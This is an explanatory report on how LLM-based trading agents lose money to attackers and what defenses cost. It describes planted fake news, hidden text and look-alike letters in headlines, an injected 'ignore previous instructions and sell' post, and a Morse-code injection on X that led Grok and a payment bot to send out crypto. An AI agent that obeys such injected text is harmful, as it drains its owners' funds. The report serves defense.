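# How a trading agent can make itself harder to exploit, and what each defense costs

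## How a trading agent loses money to others, and what it must earn

An AI trading agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads market prices and text, decides whether to buy, sell or hold an asset, and sends the order itself. Trading programs have used prices for decades, but a language model can also act on a press release, a court filing or a post on X. This ability is much of its appeal to traders, but it is also a weakness because anyone can post on X.

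Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, give a definition that fits most designs. On each trading day the agent, π, takes in a market snapshot m (the day's prices and trading volume, with indicators computed from them) and a body of text x (news, social media posts, company fundamentals, perhaps an analyst's comments). It returns a structured decision:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

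The action is buy, sell or hold, and the quantity is a whole number of shares. The last two terms are the price at which the agent will close the position at a gain and the price at which it will sell automatically to cap a loss. Wang and Saxena's test agent is 130 lines of code around a single call to a small OpenAI model. More elaborate designs make several model calls for each decision and can take minutes to reach it.

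The agent then sends the order either through a brokerage account or directly to a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Agents commonly connect to a brokerage account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that a connected agent can look up the account's value and buying power and place orders. On a blockchain, the agent signs a transaction with a cryptographic key and submits it without a broker. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, explains that this is riskier than an ordinary software connection because nobody can reverse a finalized transaction, whoever holds the key controls the money, and strangers can often see transactions before they take effect. Some blockchain agents can't submit transactions themselves and only read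 data or draft transactions for a person to approve.

### Who runs trading agents

Trading agents became a mass retail product in 2026. Robinhood, an American broker with roughly 29 million customers, let technical users connect their own agents in May. At the end of September it began offering all its customers ready-made agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models and take instructions in plain English, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). By then more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts with the earlier tool. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents, as does Interactive Brokers, according to Wang and Saxena. In Germany the broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to the major AI assistants, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

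Charles Schwab has been more cautious. The pilot it outlined in October 2026 lets traders connect one AI model but bars that model from moving client money, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*.

The customer usually bears the loss when something goes wrong. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The American insurance scheme for brokerage accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not trades the customer never intended.

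### Four routes by which others take the money

An agent's exploitability is the expected amount that others can take from it by acting on how it behaves or shaping what it reads. They can plant information, predict its orders, trade around its pending transactions or drain its wallet.

Planted information is false or doctored text or data published to make an agent trade on it. An attacker might sell a stock short, which is a bet that its price will fall, then post false bad news and buy the stock back at a lower price after agents that read the post have sold. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) summarizes a test in which headlines doctored on a single day with look-alike letters and hidden text lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who has only a public account and doesn't know the agent's model or instructions.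 One small account selling a heavily traded stock barely moves its price, so the scheme is most profitable when many agents read the same feed and react alike.

An agent that trades in a regular pattern can be exploited even if everything it reads is true. An anticipatory trader infers the agent's coming orders from its past ones and trades ahead of them or alongside them, so the price has already moved against the agent when its order arrives. *No Place to Hide* (2026), by Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, describes three wallets on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, that sold a similar amount of ether for some other token about every two minutes, over 230 times. A bot placed its own trades in the neighboring blocks. Outsiders cannot normally see the queue of waiting transactions on Base, and the bot never traded in the same block as its victims, so the authors conclude that it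 was predicting the orders, not watching them. It made a gross profit of only $206 over 239 attacks.

On many blockchains, an attacker doesn't need to predict trades, because transactions first wait in a mempool that is often public. In a sandwich attack, a trader who sees a pending purchase there buys just before it and sells just after it, leaving the victim with a worse price. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an article on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, estimates that one victim lost roughly $13 this way on March 10, 2026. The victim sent a swap of 625 USDC, a token worth a dollar, through Ethereum's public mempool and received about 2 percent less ether than the market price implied. Published totals for this kind of loss need careful reading. A public dashboard listed a profit of $2.36 million for the same attack because it had put an absurd price on some nearly worthless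 tokens left over in the attacker's bot, but the attack's two victims together lost about $113 at most.

An attacker can also drain an agent's wallet without any trade taking place. On May 4, 2026, an attacker used a message in Morse code on X to trick Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and a payment bot named Bankrbot into sending away tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Grok reportedly decoded the message into a plain instruction that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot carried it out, though the attacker never had access to the wallet's key. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Bankrbot's developer later said 80 percent of the funds had been returned. Neither program was trading at the time, but an agent that can sign its own trades may be open to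 the same trick. This kind of attack can take everything the agent can access, while the other routes take part of a trade or the value of a bad position.

### Losses without an exploiter

Agents also lose money without being exploited. An agent may misjudge a company, judge it well but be unlucky, or make a careless mistake. In February 2026, a bot named Lobstar Wilde, which had been live for less than three days, meant to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holdings, which it said were worth about $250,000. Finder describes the transfer as the bot's mistake, not the result of a trick.

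Losing to a better-informed trader is different from losing to an anticipatory trader. Suppose a fund studies a retailer's accounts, expects poor results and sells its shares to the agent. The agent loses money when the results come out, but the fund would have sold to anyone at that price, and it neither knew nor cared how the agent behaved. The fund had an advantage because it knew more about the asset, whereas an anticipatory trader has one because it knows about the agent. The agent can remove the anticipatory trader's advantage by behaving differently. To avoid losing to the fund, it needs better judgment about retailers, which defenses against exploitation don't provide.

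### The accounting

An agent's edge is the average profit per trade, before costs, that it gets from knowing or predicting something the price does not yet reflect. Because it is an average, it already contains the honest mistakes and the trades against better-informed sellers, and neither needs a line of its own. Multiplied by the number of trades in a year, it is the first term in this identity:

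net income = edge − ordinary trading costs − running costs − losses to exploiters − cost of defenses

Ordinary trading costs are what any trader would pay for the same order: commissions or blockchain fees, the gap between the buying and selling prices, and the small price move the order causes. Running costs are the bills for the language model and data. Robinhood plans to charge its customers standard usage rates for most models, and its executives told *Fortune* that the cost of most transactions will be negligible. The cost may not be negligible for a customer whose agent does a lot of research before each order.

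A hardened agent is one that has adopted defenses and bears their cost. A defense doesn't add to the agent's edge. It can only reduce losses to exploiters, so it is worth having only if it reduces them by more than it costs. An agent that nobody would bother to attack therefore loses money by hardening.

Part of the cost of these defenses is a lower return. An agent that waits for a second source before trading will trade later, often after the price has moved. If it varies the size and timing of its orders to hide a pattern, it will sometimes trade at a worse moment than it would have chosen. When a good trade comes along, it can't use the money it has put out of an attacker's reach.

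Other defenses limit the information an agent can use or the assets it can trade. An agent that ignores posts from unknown accounts will miss the occasional true one, and an agent that uses only the safer kinds of market can't trade assets that are available only elsewhere. Skipping a trade loses its edge but saves the trading costs, while delaying a trade shrinks its edge without reducing those costs.

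### How fast an edge fades

The price of delay depends on how quickly other traders act on the same information. A convenient measure is the half-life of the edge, the time in which half the profit from a signal disappears. After a delay t, with a half-life h, the share of the edge that remains is

share left = 2^(−t/h)

A delay of one half-life leaves half of the profit, and a delay of two leaves a quarter. The formula assumes that the edge decays at a constant rate, so a given delay removes the same fraction of the remaining profit however old the news was when the agent read it. Real signals decay less regularly, so the formula is an approximation.

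A signal from the slow reappraisal of a company after a long regulatory filing might have a half-life of 30 minutes. A 12-second delay is 1/150 of that half-life and removes about 0.5 percent of the edge, while a 10-minute delay is a third of it and removes about 21 percent. A signal from a headline that other machines also process might have a half-life of 30 seconds. The same 12-second delay would then remove about 24 percent of the edge, and a 10-minute delay, which is 20 half-lives, would leave about a millionth of it.

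So a check that barely affects one agent's returns can wipe out another's. Robinhood's customers can require their agent to ask for final approval before each transaction, which delays the trade until the customer responds. Slow deliberation by the agent has the same effect. Wang and Saxena built their test agent around a single model call because they think that if an agent takes minutes to decide, the advantage from trading on news is already gone.

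Some of the decay may also happen before the agent reads the news. *Track or Follow?* (2026) tested a trading system that reads news on the web. The paper compared the effect the system expected from each news item with the stock's abnormal return, which is the part of its price move that the wider market does not explain. In an exploratory analysis, the correlation was strongest in the trading session of the event. An agent that learns of events from web articles may therefore be trading after faster readers have used most of the edge.

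### The example account

This report uses an invented account to estimate what each defense costs. The account holds $10,000 and makes 1,000 orders a year of $2,500 each, about four per trading day. Its edge is 20 basis points (0.2%), with a half-life of 30 minutes. All the figures are made up, including the costs in this table.

| | Per year | Per order | Basis points of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
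| Edge | $5,000 | $5.00 | 20 |
| Ordinary trading costs | −$2,000 | −$2.00 | −8 |
| Running costs | −$500 | −$0.50 | −2 |
| Net income if nobody attacks | $2,500 | $2.50 | 10 |

A return of 25 percent a year is a generous assumption. Whether language-model agents have any edge at all is in dispute, and one study is titled *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026). This example assumes a healthy edge because an agent without one would have no profit to defend.

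The account must earn 10 basis points on every order to cover its ordinary bills. Losses to exploiters and the cost of defenses must come out of the other 10, which amount to $2,500 a year. A sandwich attack that took 2 percent of a $2,500 order, the rate in the March 2026 case, would cost $50, or the edge on ten orders. Fifty such attacks, one in every twenty orders, would use up the year's $2,500. A thief who emptied the account once would take four times that amount.

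Delay reduces the same margin. With a half-life of 30 minutes, waiting 12 seconds before every order would reduce the account's profit by about $23 a year, and waiting 10 minutes would reduce it by about $1,030. Trading and running costs take half of the edge, so the account breaks even when the delay is one half-life. If the half-life were 30 seconds, the 12-second wait would cost about $1,210 a year, and a 10-minute wait would leave no edge to cover the $2,500 in costs.

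## Deciding which news to ignore

An agent that reads the open web can clean the text it reads, block suspicious items, use a stronger model, trade less readily on news, or stop trading on unverified news. The drawbacks grow roughly in that order. Cleaning a headline takes a fraction of a second, while ignoring unverified news means missing every trade it would have prompted.

### Cleaning the text

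Some doctored headlines look normal to a person but not to a program. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, ran the test of such headlines mentioned earlier. Their system trades ten large American stocks. For each stock, a neural network forecasts the next day's price from the last 50 days of trading, and a language model scores each headline about the company from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The system averages the scores over seven days, combines the average with the price forecast and places at most one order per stock at the next morning's open. In a 14-month simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, it returned 19.22 percent on $1 million, compared with 7.9 percent without the news.

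The simulated attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day. One method replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same, so the system could not tell which company the headline was about and ignored it. This worked on 99.1 percent of 6,012 headlines. The other method added the words "losses and layoffs" in web code that browsers don't display, which reversed the model's reading of about two thirds of the headlines.

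Rizvani and colleagues repeated the simulation for every stock and every day with a headline to alter. Look-alike letters lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and hidden text lowered it by 3.18. The worst case for both was 17.7 points, from headlines about Tesla on February 28, 2024. (The paper calls these annual returns, but they cover the full 14 months.) Some attacks raised the victim's return instead, including look-alike letters in Nvidia headlines one day later, which raised it by 4.58 points. Such a wide spread suggests that luck plays a large part, because one changed order frees or ties up cash, which changes the orders after it. An attacker who has to choose a day in advance should expect an effect near the average.

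Even the worst attack left the system with a profit of about 1.5 percent. The owner sees only the return with the attack, so 15 percent looks ordinary even if it would have been 19 percent otherwise. Rizvani and colleagues argue that a victim who is still making money may therefore never look for a cause.

The look-alike letters are easy to fix. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small module that changes Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters before the model reads the headline. It stopped their own attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. That delay would reduce an edge with a half-life of 30 seconds by about 0.2 percent.

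However, the module handles only the substitutions on its list. An attacker could write "Goog|e" with a vertical bar, but a module that turned every bar into an "l" would garble genuine headlines that use the bar as a separator. Hidden text also comes in many forms, such as letters of size zero or almost the same color as the background. Of the four popular web-scraping tools that Rizvani and colleagues examined, only one removed hidden text and none normalized characters by default, so an agent's owner probably has to add both steps. They take so few resources that almost any agent can use them, but they don't stop a false sentence written in ordinary, visible letters.

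### Filtering suspicious items

A filter can look for two kinds of hostile text: injected instructions, such as a post telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and sell, and false reports. Wang and Saxena compared the two on their test agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, in about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. They measured the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the added text changed the agent's decision.

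Fabricated news succeeded 62 percent of the time, while injected instructions succeeded 14 percent of the time, or 16 percent excluding attacks on tools the agent didn't have. An instruction to abandon the trading policy conflicts with that policy, but the policy tells the agent to act on news such as a report of a scandal. Random variation doesn't explain the changed decisions, because the agent repeated its original decision in all 150 runs without an attack.

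Two short templates for fake news each changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. One reported the chief executive's arrest overnight, and the other reported the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. Surrounding a fake with up to 240 other headlines made no difference, although those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the claim. Fake reports succeeded only 7 percent of the time when they named a different company from the one the agent was deciding on.

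The wording of a report mattered more than its claim. When Wang and Saxena removed the source ("federal investigators") or the urgent phrasing ("BREAKING", "this morning") from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100 percent to 0, even though the report still described an arrest. Adding "unconfirmed reports suggest" to such templates cut success by 60 to 80 percent. This part of the study used only one stock per template and five runs per wording, so the drop might be smaller on other stocks.

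Genuine breaking news is often urgent and cites sources, so a filter that blocks every urgent post citing a source would block the news most useful to the agent.

Wang and Saxena extend this point to every filter that reads only the text of a single item. Such a filter is a function D(x) that takes a text x and returns 1 (block) or 0 (pass). The truth of a sentence about an arrest depends on events in the world, so the same sentence can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. D must return the same answer on both days because it receives only the sentence.

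Most fakes are not word-for-word copies of true reports, so in practice the question is how much the two differ. Call the share of fakes that a filter blocks its detection rate. Its false-positive rate is the share of genuine reports that it wrongly blocks. For any filter of this kind,

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ d

where d measures how far apart fakes and genuine reports are as populations of text. It is 0 if every possible text is equally common among both and 1 if they have no texts in common. If d is 0, a filter that blocks 60 percent of fakes also blocks 60 percent of genuine reports. If d is 0.3, a filter that blocks 5 percent of genuine reports can block at most 35 percent of fakes.

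The logic is sound, but Wang and Saxena don't measure how small attackers can make d. They infer the overlap from their wording test and give no results for a text filter on a mixture of fake and genuine news. Text does contain some clues, since many hoaxes are clumsy and some contradict information a model already has. The two templates that never failed said "this company" instead of giving a name, which would be odd in a newswire headline. But such clues are easy to remove. When Wang and Saxena added the company's name to both templates, the templates still succeeded every time. An attacker can also keep rewriting a post until it gets past a known filter, so a filter will probably do worse against new hoaxes than its record against last year's suggests.

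The argument doesn't apply to a filter that uses other information, such as who published the report, whether independent outlets confirm it, or what the market is doing.

A filter that blocks all news has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a filter is good. Wang and Saxena therefore want researchers to report attack success at a fixed false-positive rate, measured on realistic news. To see how much false positives can matter, suppose that a quarter of the example account's orders, 250 a year, follow genuine news. Each earns $5 and costs $2 to trade, so blocking a genuine report gives up $3. Suppose also that the agent loses $75, or 3 percent of an order, on each false report it trades on. The table compares two filters that both block 90 percent of false reports.

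| Change in annual income | 12 false reports a year | 2 false reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks 5% of genuine reports | +$773 | +$98 |
| Filter that blocks 60% of genuine reports | +$360 | −$315 |

The two filters have the same attack success rate, but an account that rarely meets a fake would lose money by using the second.

### Using a stronger model

A more capable model can compare a claim with the other information it has. Wang and Saxena replayed five strong attacks on five stocks and found that they succeeded 65 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 44 percent on the larger GPT-4o. Fake panels of technical indicators and fake agreement among several sources stopped working on the larger model because they conflicted with the real market data in the agent's input. The reports of an arrest and a resignation contradicted nothing in that input, and they still succeeded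 93 percent of the time.

GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better overall, at 45 percent. Those two reports did not sway it on the two stocks where it would otherwise have held, but they often did on the other three. The fake indicator panels also misled it 60 percent of the time.

The way a test presents fake headlines can make a model look safer than it is. In most of their runs, Wang and Saxena labeled the fake headline as adversarial. They then tried 12 strong attacks on four models, both with the label and without it. In the unlabeled runs, they put the fake at the top of the feed like any other headline.

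| Model | Attack success, labeled | Attack success, unlabeled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune only as long as the label was there, and real attackers don't label their posts.

The effect of Rizvani and colleagues' doctored headlines depended heavily on the model. With OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that recognized and corrected the Cyrillic letters, the look-alike attack changed the final return by only 0.5 points on average. With FinBERT, the small finance model in their main system, the average change in either direction was 4.46 points. But without an attack, o3 returned 16.8 percent and FinBERT 19.2 percent. On these figures, switching to o3 gives up about 2.4 points whether or not an attack occurs and saves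 about 3.2 if one does, so it pays only if the chance of an attack during the 14 months is above about three in four. The gap in returns without an attack comes from a single backtest and may be chance. The cleaning module also removes the same Cyrillic letters, at almost no cost.

Stronger models than these are now in use, but they may not resist more attacks. In the simulated market described in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), agents saw a stock's price and an accurate signal of its true value. When they also read a mixture of ordinary commentary, all three models tested always traded toward the true value. The researchers then replaced the commentary with eight items that all claimed the signal was 25 to 30 percent too high. When every trader in the market ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash traded toward the true value 68 percent of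 the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 42 percent of the time.

The test was harsh because the agents read unanimous commentary with instructions to trade on a lower estimate and had no way to check whether it was right. But an agent that reads about an arrest in a single post can't check the claim either, and better reasoning doesn't supply the missing information. Ross and colleagues also found, across seven models, that more capable models tended to trade more alike, even after accounting for the gap between price and value. That helps an attacker whose scheme depends on many agents making the same mistake.

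### Trading more cautiously

An owner can also tell the agent to trade more cautiously. Wang and Saxena tested three trading modes on five stocks. Fabricated news succeeded 70 percent of the time in aggressive mode, 55 percent in medium and 28 percent in conservative. In conservative mode, it never succeeded on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which the agent would otherwise have held, but it succeeded 70 percent of the time on Amazon and Tesla, which the agent would otherwise have bought. On Tesla, conservative mode did worse than aggressive mode, in which the fake news succeeded 50 percent of the time. Caution seems to stop fake news from starting a trade, but not from canceling one that the agent already wanted to make.

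A cautious agent will also miss some genuine opportunities, and this comparison doesn't show how many. *TradeTrap* (2025) gives some idea of the trade-off by comparing an adaptive agent, which moved freely in and out of stocks, with a procedural one, which followed set steps and stayed diversified. Genuine news lifted the adaptive agent's returns above the market benchmark, with larger swings. Fake news badly distorted its trading, while the procedural agent stayed close to its normal path over the month.

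How much caution is worthwhile depends on how much a fooled agent loses. In Wang and Saxena's backtest, the agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow $10,000 more, and each fake that made it buy led to about $16,000 of purchases. A cap on position size would shrink the trade even if the fake still worked. Yet a single forced trade hardly affected profit. Over two months and six stocks, the average victim finished $30 ahead after one false bullish report and $125 ahead after one false bearish report, but ordinary price movements could easily produce differences that small. Fakes repeated throughout the period had larger effects. Victims of bullish campaigns gained $1,309 on average, mostly because one stock soared, and victims of bearish campaigns lost $309.

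These results leave out an important way to lose money, because the backtest used historical prices, which the hoax could not move. In a real market, an agent may buy after a hoax has pushed the price up and then lose money when the price falls back. Wang and Saxena put the price impact of one agent's forced order at only $5 to $20, even in a thinly traded stock, but many agents trading at once could have a far larger impact. In an earlier study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a single fake headline crashed a simulated market of 400 agents in every run. The $75 loss assumed for the example account is therefore plausible for a hoax that fools many agents but too high for one that fools a single small account.

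### How quickly news loses its value

In the most heavily traded stocks, the profit from trading on news disappears within seconds, so an agent that can't react that fast loses little by ignoring it. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) tested a simple rule on 50 such American stocks after earnings announcements from 2008 to 2020. The rule was to buy if earnings beat expectations and sell if they fell short. At the prices actually on offer, it earned 0.72 percent per trade without delay and 0.41 percent after a five-second delay. If the profit decayed exponentially, its half-life was about six seconds. With longer delays, the average profit was not statistically distinguishable from zero. From 2016 on, the rule made no significant profit at the available prices even without a delay.

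*Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of news, using 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 American stocks from 2023 to 2026. From five trading days before publication to the close of publication day, the average stock moved 0.579 percent in the direction of the news, relative to the market. Twenty trading days later, that move had shrunk to 0.204 percent. Stocks moved 0.36 percent in the direction of a rumor on the day it appeared, but only 0.01 percent on the day of the next ordinary report of the same type.

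Some of the early movement appears because journalists write about price moves that have already happened, not because traders anticipated the news. When Kargarzadeh and colleagues kept only the first report of each story, the move before and on the day of earnings news shrank from 1.41 to 1.02 percent. They used daily closing prices, so their data can't show how much an agent could earn in the first few minutes.

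Language models have made money from headlines in backtests, but less each year. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 rate headlines about 4,123 American stocks from October 2021 to May 2024. Buying stocks with good overnight news and selling short those with bad news earned 34 basis points a day before trading costs. They think only traders with very low costs could profit from this. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which divides its average return above the risk-free rate by how much its returns vary, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024. They suggest the growing use of language models is one reason. If so, the profit has probably shrunk further since.

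Some backtests may overstate the profit because the model's training data included what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that a one-step improvement in a model's rating of a headline predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. The effect was about a third stronger when a measure of the model's recall was one standard deviation above average. Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided this problem by using only headlines published after GPT-4's training data ended.

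Some news keeps its value for much longer. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, used a language model to turn 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022 into strings of numbers. They then removed the part of those numbers that they could predict from known facts about each company. The remainder predicted returns for up to 18 months. A portfolio built on it had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1, or 1.4 when limited to larger companies. The portfolio used each month's articles only at the end of the month, when many hoaxes would have been exposed. A $10,000 account can't easily copy a portfolio spread over thousands of stocks, but the result suggests that an agent can ignore breaking news without giving up on news entirely.

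### Ignoring unverified news altogether

If the example account meets 12 false reports a year and loses $75 on each, they cost it $900. Ignoring all unverified news would avoid that loss but give up $3 on each of 250 orders, or $750. The account would gain $150, plus whatever it saved on model and data bills. This small gain depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Losses avoided | Profit forgone | Change in annual income |
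|---|---|---|---|
| 12 false reports at $75 each | $900 | $750 | +$150 |
| Only 2 false reports a year | $150 | $750 | −$600 |
| Only $20 lost per false report | $240 | $750 | −$510 |
| News orders have an edge of 12 basis points, not 20 | $900 | $250 | +$650 |

With 12 reports a year, the option breaks even if each one loses $62.50. The evidence on how fast markets absorb news makes the last row more likely, especially for large stocks, where a slow agent may already have no edge. Wang and Saxena estimate that a single forced trade does little damage, which points toward the third row. An owner who doesn't know how often the agent sees false reports can't tell which row applies.

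Even this drastic rule doesn't stop every fake, because a trusted source can publish one. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, which an agent that trusted only established news organizations would have accepted. American stocks lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

A less costly defense is to ignore only certain kinds of news. A filter can sort reports by topic, such as lawsuits, mergers or dividends, even if it can't tell whether they are true. In Wang and Saxena's tests, fakes succeeded most often when they concerned regulation (67 percent), company insiders and management (64 percent) and corporate actions such as mergers and buybacks (58 percent). Kargarzadeh and colleagues found little profit in following several of these kinds of news after publication. From the sixth to the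 twentieth trading day, compared with similar stocks in the news, prices showed no clear drift after legal and merger news and partly reversed after leadership news. An agent that trades over days or weeks could therefore ignore unverified legal, merger and leadership reports and lose little profit, though one that trades within minutes may give up more.

Earnings news is harder to give up because prices kept drifting in the direction of the news by 0.22 percent over the same period, which is about the example account's edge before costs. Fakes work here too, and a false report of strong earnings changed the test agent's decision 71 percent of the time. But companies publish their results in official filings, usually at times they announce in advance, so the agent can check the real figures before it trades.

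## Checking a report against other sources before trading

Unlike earnings results, news of an arrest doesn't come on a date announced in advance. Before trading on such news, an agent can look for confirmation outside the post that reported it. The search takes time, and an agent that searches carelessly will mistake copies of the post for independent confirmation.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a post on X reports that federal agents arrested a company's chief executive this morning. The agent first reduces the post to a claim that another source could confirm or contradict, stating who was involved, which company, what happened and when. This lets the agent drop posts that contain nothing to check, such as a remark that the mood around a stock has turned, but it doesn't show whether the remaining claims are true. Attackers can't easily get around this step by switching to vague posts,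 because those steer an agent less reliably. In Wang and Saxena's experiments, when fake regulatory news changed the test agent's decision, the new decision was the one the attacker wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for vague claims about sentiment.

Next, the agent looks for a statement from the company. American companies must report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission on a form called an 8-K, which anyone can read online. The agent can often check immediately because the filing is already public. *Track or Follow?* found that 72 percent of news items about earnings filings appeared after the filing. A filing shows that the company made a statement, but not that the statement is true. The agent can learn little from a missing filing, because companies generally have four business days to submit one and a true rumor can appear before they do.

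A press release is weaker evidence than a filing because outsiders can fake press releases. In 2000, a fake release sent through a press-release wire cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents could act only on claims the issuer has signed, but so far the infrastructure for this exists only for official filings.

The agent then looks for an outlet that did its own reporting. A second article counts as another source if it cites a court record or an official that the first did not. If both articles cite the same post, the agent still has only one source. Links, shared wording and publication times can reveal copying, but finding no sign of copying doesn't prove that two articles are independent. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how AI research agents track the origin of claims, includes cases where two seemingly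 separate citation chains lead back to the same page.

The last check is the stock's price and trading volume. If the arrest is public knowledge and the price hasn't moved after an hour, the report is probably false or unimportant. A sharp fall shows only that other traders believe the report, and traders also believed a false report in 2013 of explosions at the White House. The price also shows how much profit is left. If the stock has already fallen as far as the agent expected, the agent has no reason to sell even if the report is true.

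The agent can now trade, wait or drop the report. It should wait only if a source that would normally carry the news hasn't had time to do so, and only up to a fixed limit. If the limit passes or a good source contradicts the claim, it should drop the report. It can also make a smaller trade on weaker evidence.

*Track or Follow?* implements part of this procedure in ordinary code. Its trading system excludes a stock over a serious problem only if two different bylines report the problem and either a severe 8-K or an abnormal price move supports the reports. An attacker can invent two bylines, and a successful hoax may cause the price move, but the 8-K is much harder to fake.

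### Why independence matters more than the number of sources

The value of a second source depends on how often it would carry the report if the report were false. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write the agent's belief as odds, meaning the number of true reports for each false one. When a second source carries the report,

new odds = old odds × (chance it carries a true report ÷ chance it carries a planted one)

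The example account receives 250 genuine reports and 12 planted false ones a year, so the odds that any one report is true are about 21 to 1. Suppose a second source carries every true report but only one in six of the planted ones. If it confirms a report, the odds rise sixfold, to 125 to 1. A source that copies everything from the first also repeats every planted report, so confirmation from even ten such sources leaves the odds at 21 to 1.

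This difference decides whether the account should trade. A true report earns it $3 after trading costs and a false one loses $75, so trading pays only if the odds are better than 25 to 1. The unchecked feed falls just short, and no number of copies changes that, but a single independent confirmation is more than enough. (After a ten-minute wait, a true report earns only $1.97, which raises the threshold to 38 to 1.)

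Language models don't reliably distinguish independent sources from repetitions of the same source. *LaunderBench* describes an agent that calls a date widely documented even though every page it found traces back to one anonymous forum post, whose author admitted to guessing. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount exact repetitions, but it warns that several agents may add little independent evidence if they share a model family, a collection of documents or an upstream tool. Rewording can also hide repetition. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrases of one argument outweighed support from distinct arguments.

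One remedy is to group reports by origin before the model reads them, as *Record Grouping* proposes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) mentions a stricter design that keeps only one report from each family of sources. *Track or Follow?* groups items with overlapping headlines and gives larger groups slightly more weight, so ten versions of a story count about 1.6 times as much as one. This still gives copies too much weight, and it gives independent reports too little, but it prevents an attacker from outweighing other reports through repetition alone.

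An attacker can sway an unprotected model more often by planting more articles. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) planted articles among 17.4 million real ones and asked language models to forecast 500 events, mostly from prediction markets. In their main tests, one planted article per question pushed 56 percent of the forecasts that could be flipped across the 50 percent line, and ten pushed 89 percent. About 12 percent flipped by chance when the researchers reran the forecasts without an attack. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

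In Lu and Zhang's study, the same articles moved the forecast by about 21 percentage points whether their labels named a major wire service or an obscure website. In Wang and Saxena's study, the source did affect the trading agent. Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the trading task, but the two studies also varied the source information in different ways. Lu and Zhang changed a label attached to the article, while Wang and Saxena removed the words "federal investigators" from the claim.

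Lu and Zhang also tested two defenses. The first accepted only the 2,000 most common publishers, which reduced the effect of articles from unknown sites to the level of chance. But when the attacker put an approved publisher's name on the same articles, 77 percent of forecasts flipped. An agent therefore has to verify the web domain or a signed feed, not the name printed on the article. The second defense made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. One planted article then flipped 18 percent of forecasts, close to chance, but five still flipped 52 percent because they usually outnumbered the genuine articles.

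### Cross-checking by a team of models

Many trading agents split the work among several language models so that one might catch another's mistakes. Wang and Saxena compared four arrangements on eight stocks, with five kinds of planted information and five runs of each.

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One model decides alone | 75% |
| Chain: a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
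| Three separate analysts report to an aggregator, who reports to a trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |

The planted story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run of all three team designs. When the analysts worked separately, the aggregator compared the story with the other assessments and with real market indicators, then passed on a hedged summary, and the trader usually did not act on it. In the debate, the analysts read one another's views, the story spread, and the trader saw three analysts who agreed. Their agreement was no stronger evidence than one opinion, because they had all read the same post. Fabricated hard facts, such as an arrest, succeeded 100 percent of the time against the debate and 12 percent against the aggregator.

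The aggregator's result is only partly reassuring because all its analysts read the same feed. They could compare the claim with market indicators but couldn't find out whether anyone had been arrested, so they would probably have hedged a true report of an arrest as well. Wang and Saxena report a false-positive rate near zero for the design, but they measured it on an ordinary feed, not on genuine breaking news of the same kind. They did not test checking across independent feeds. A report's claim that other sources agree is no substitute for checking them, since planted text that merely described several sources reaching the same conclusion succeeded 62 percent of the time in their main test.

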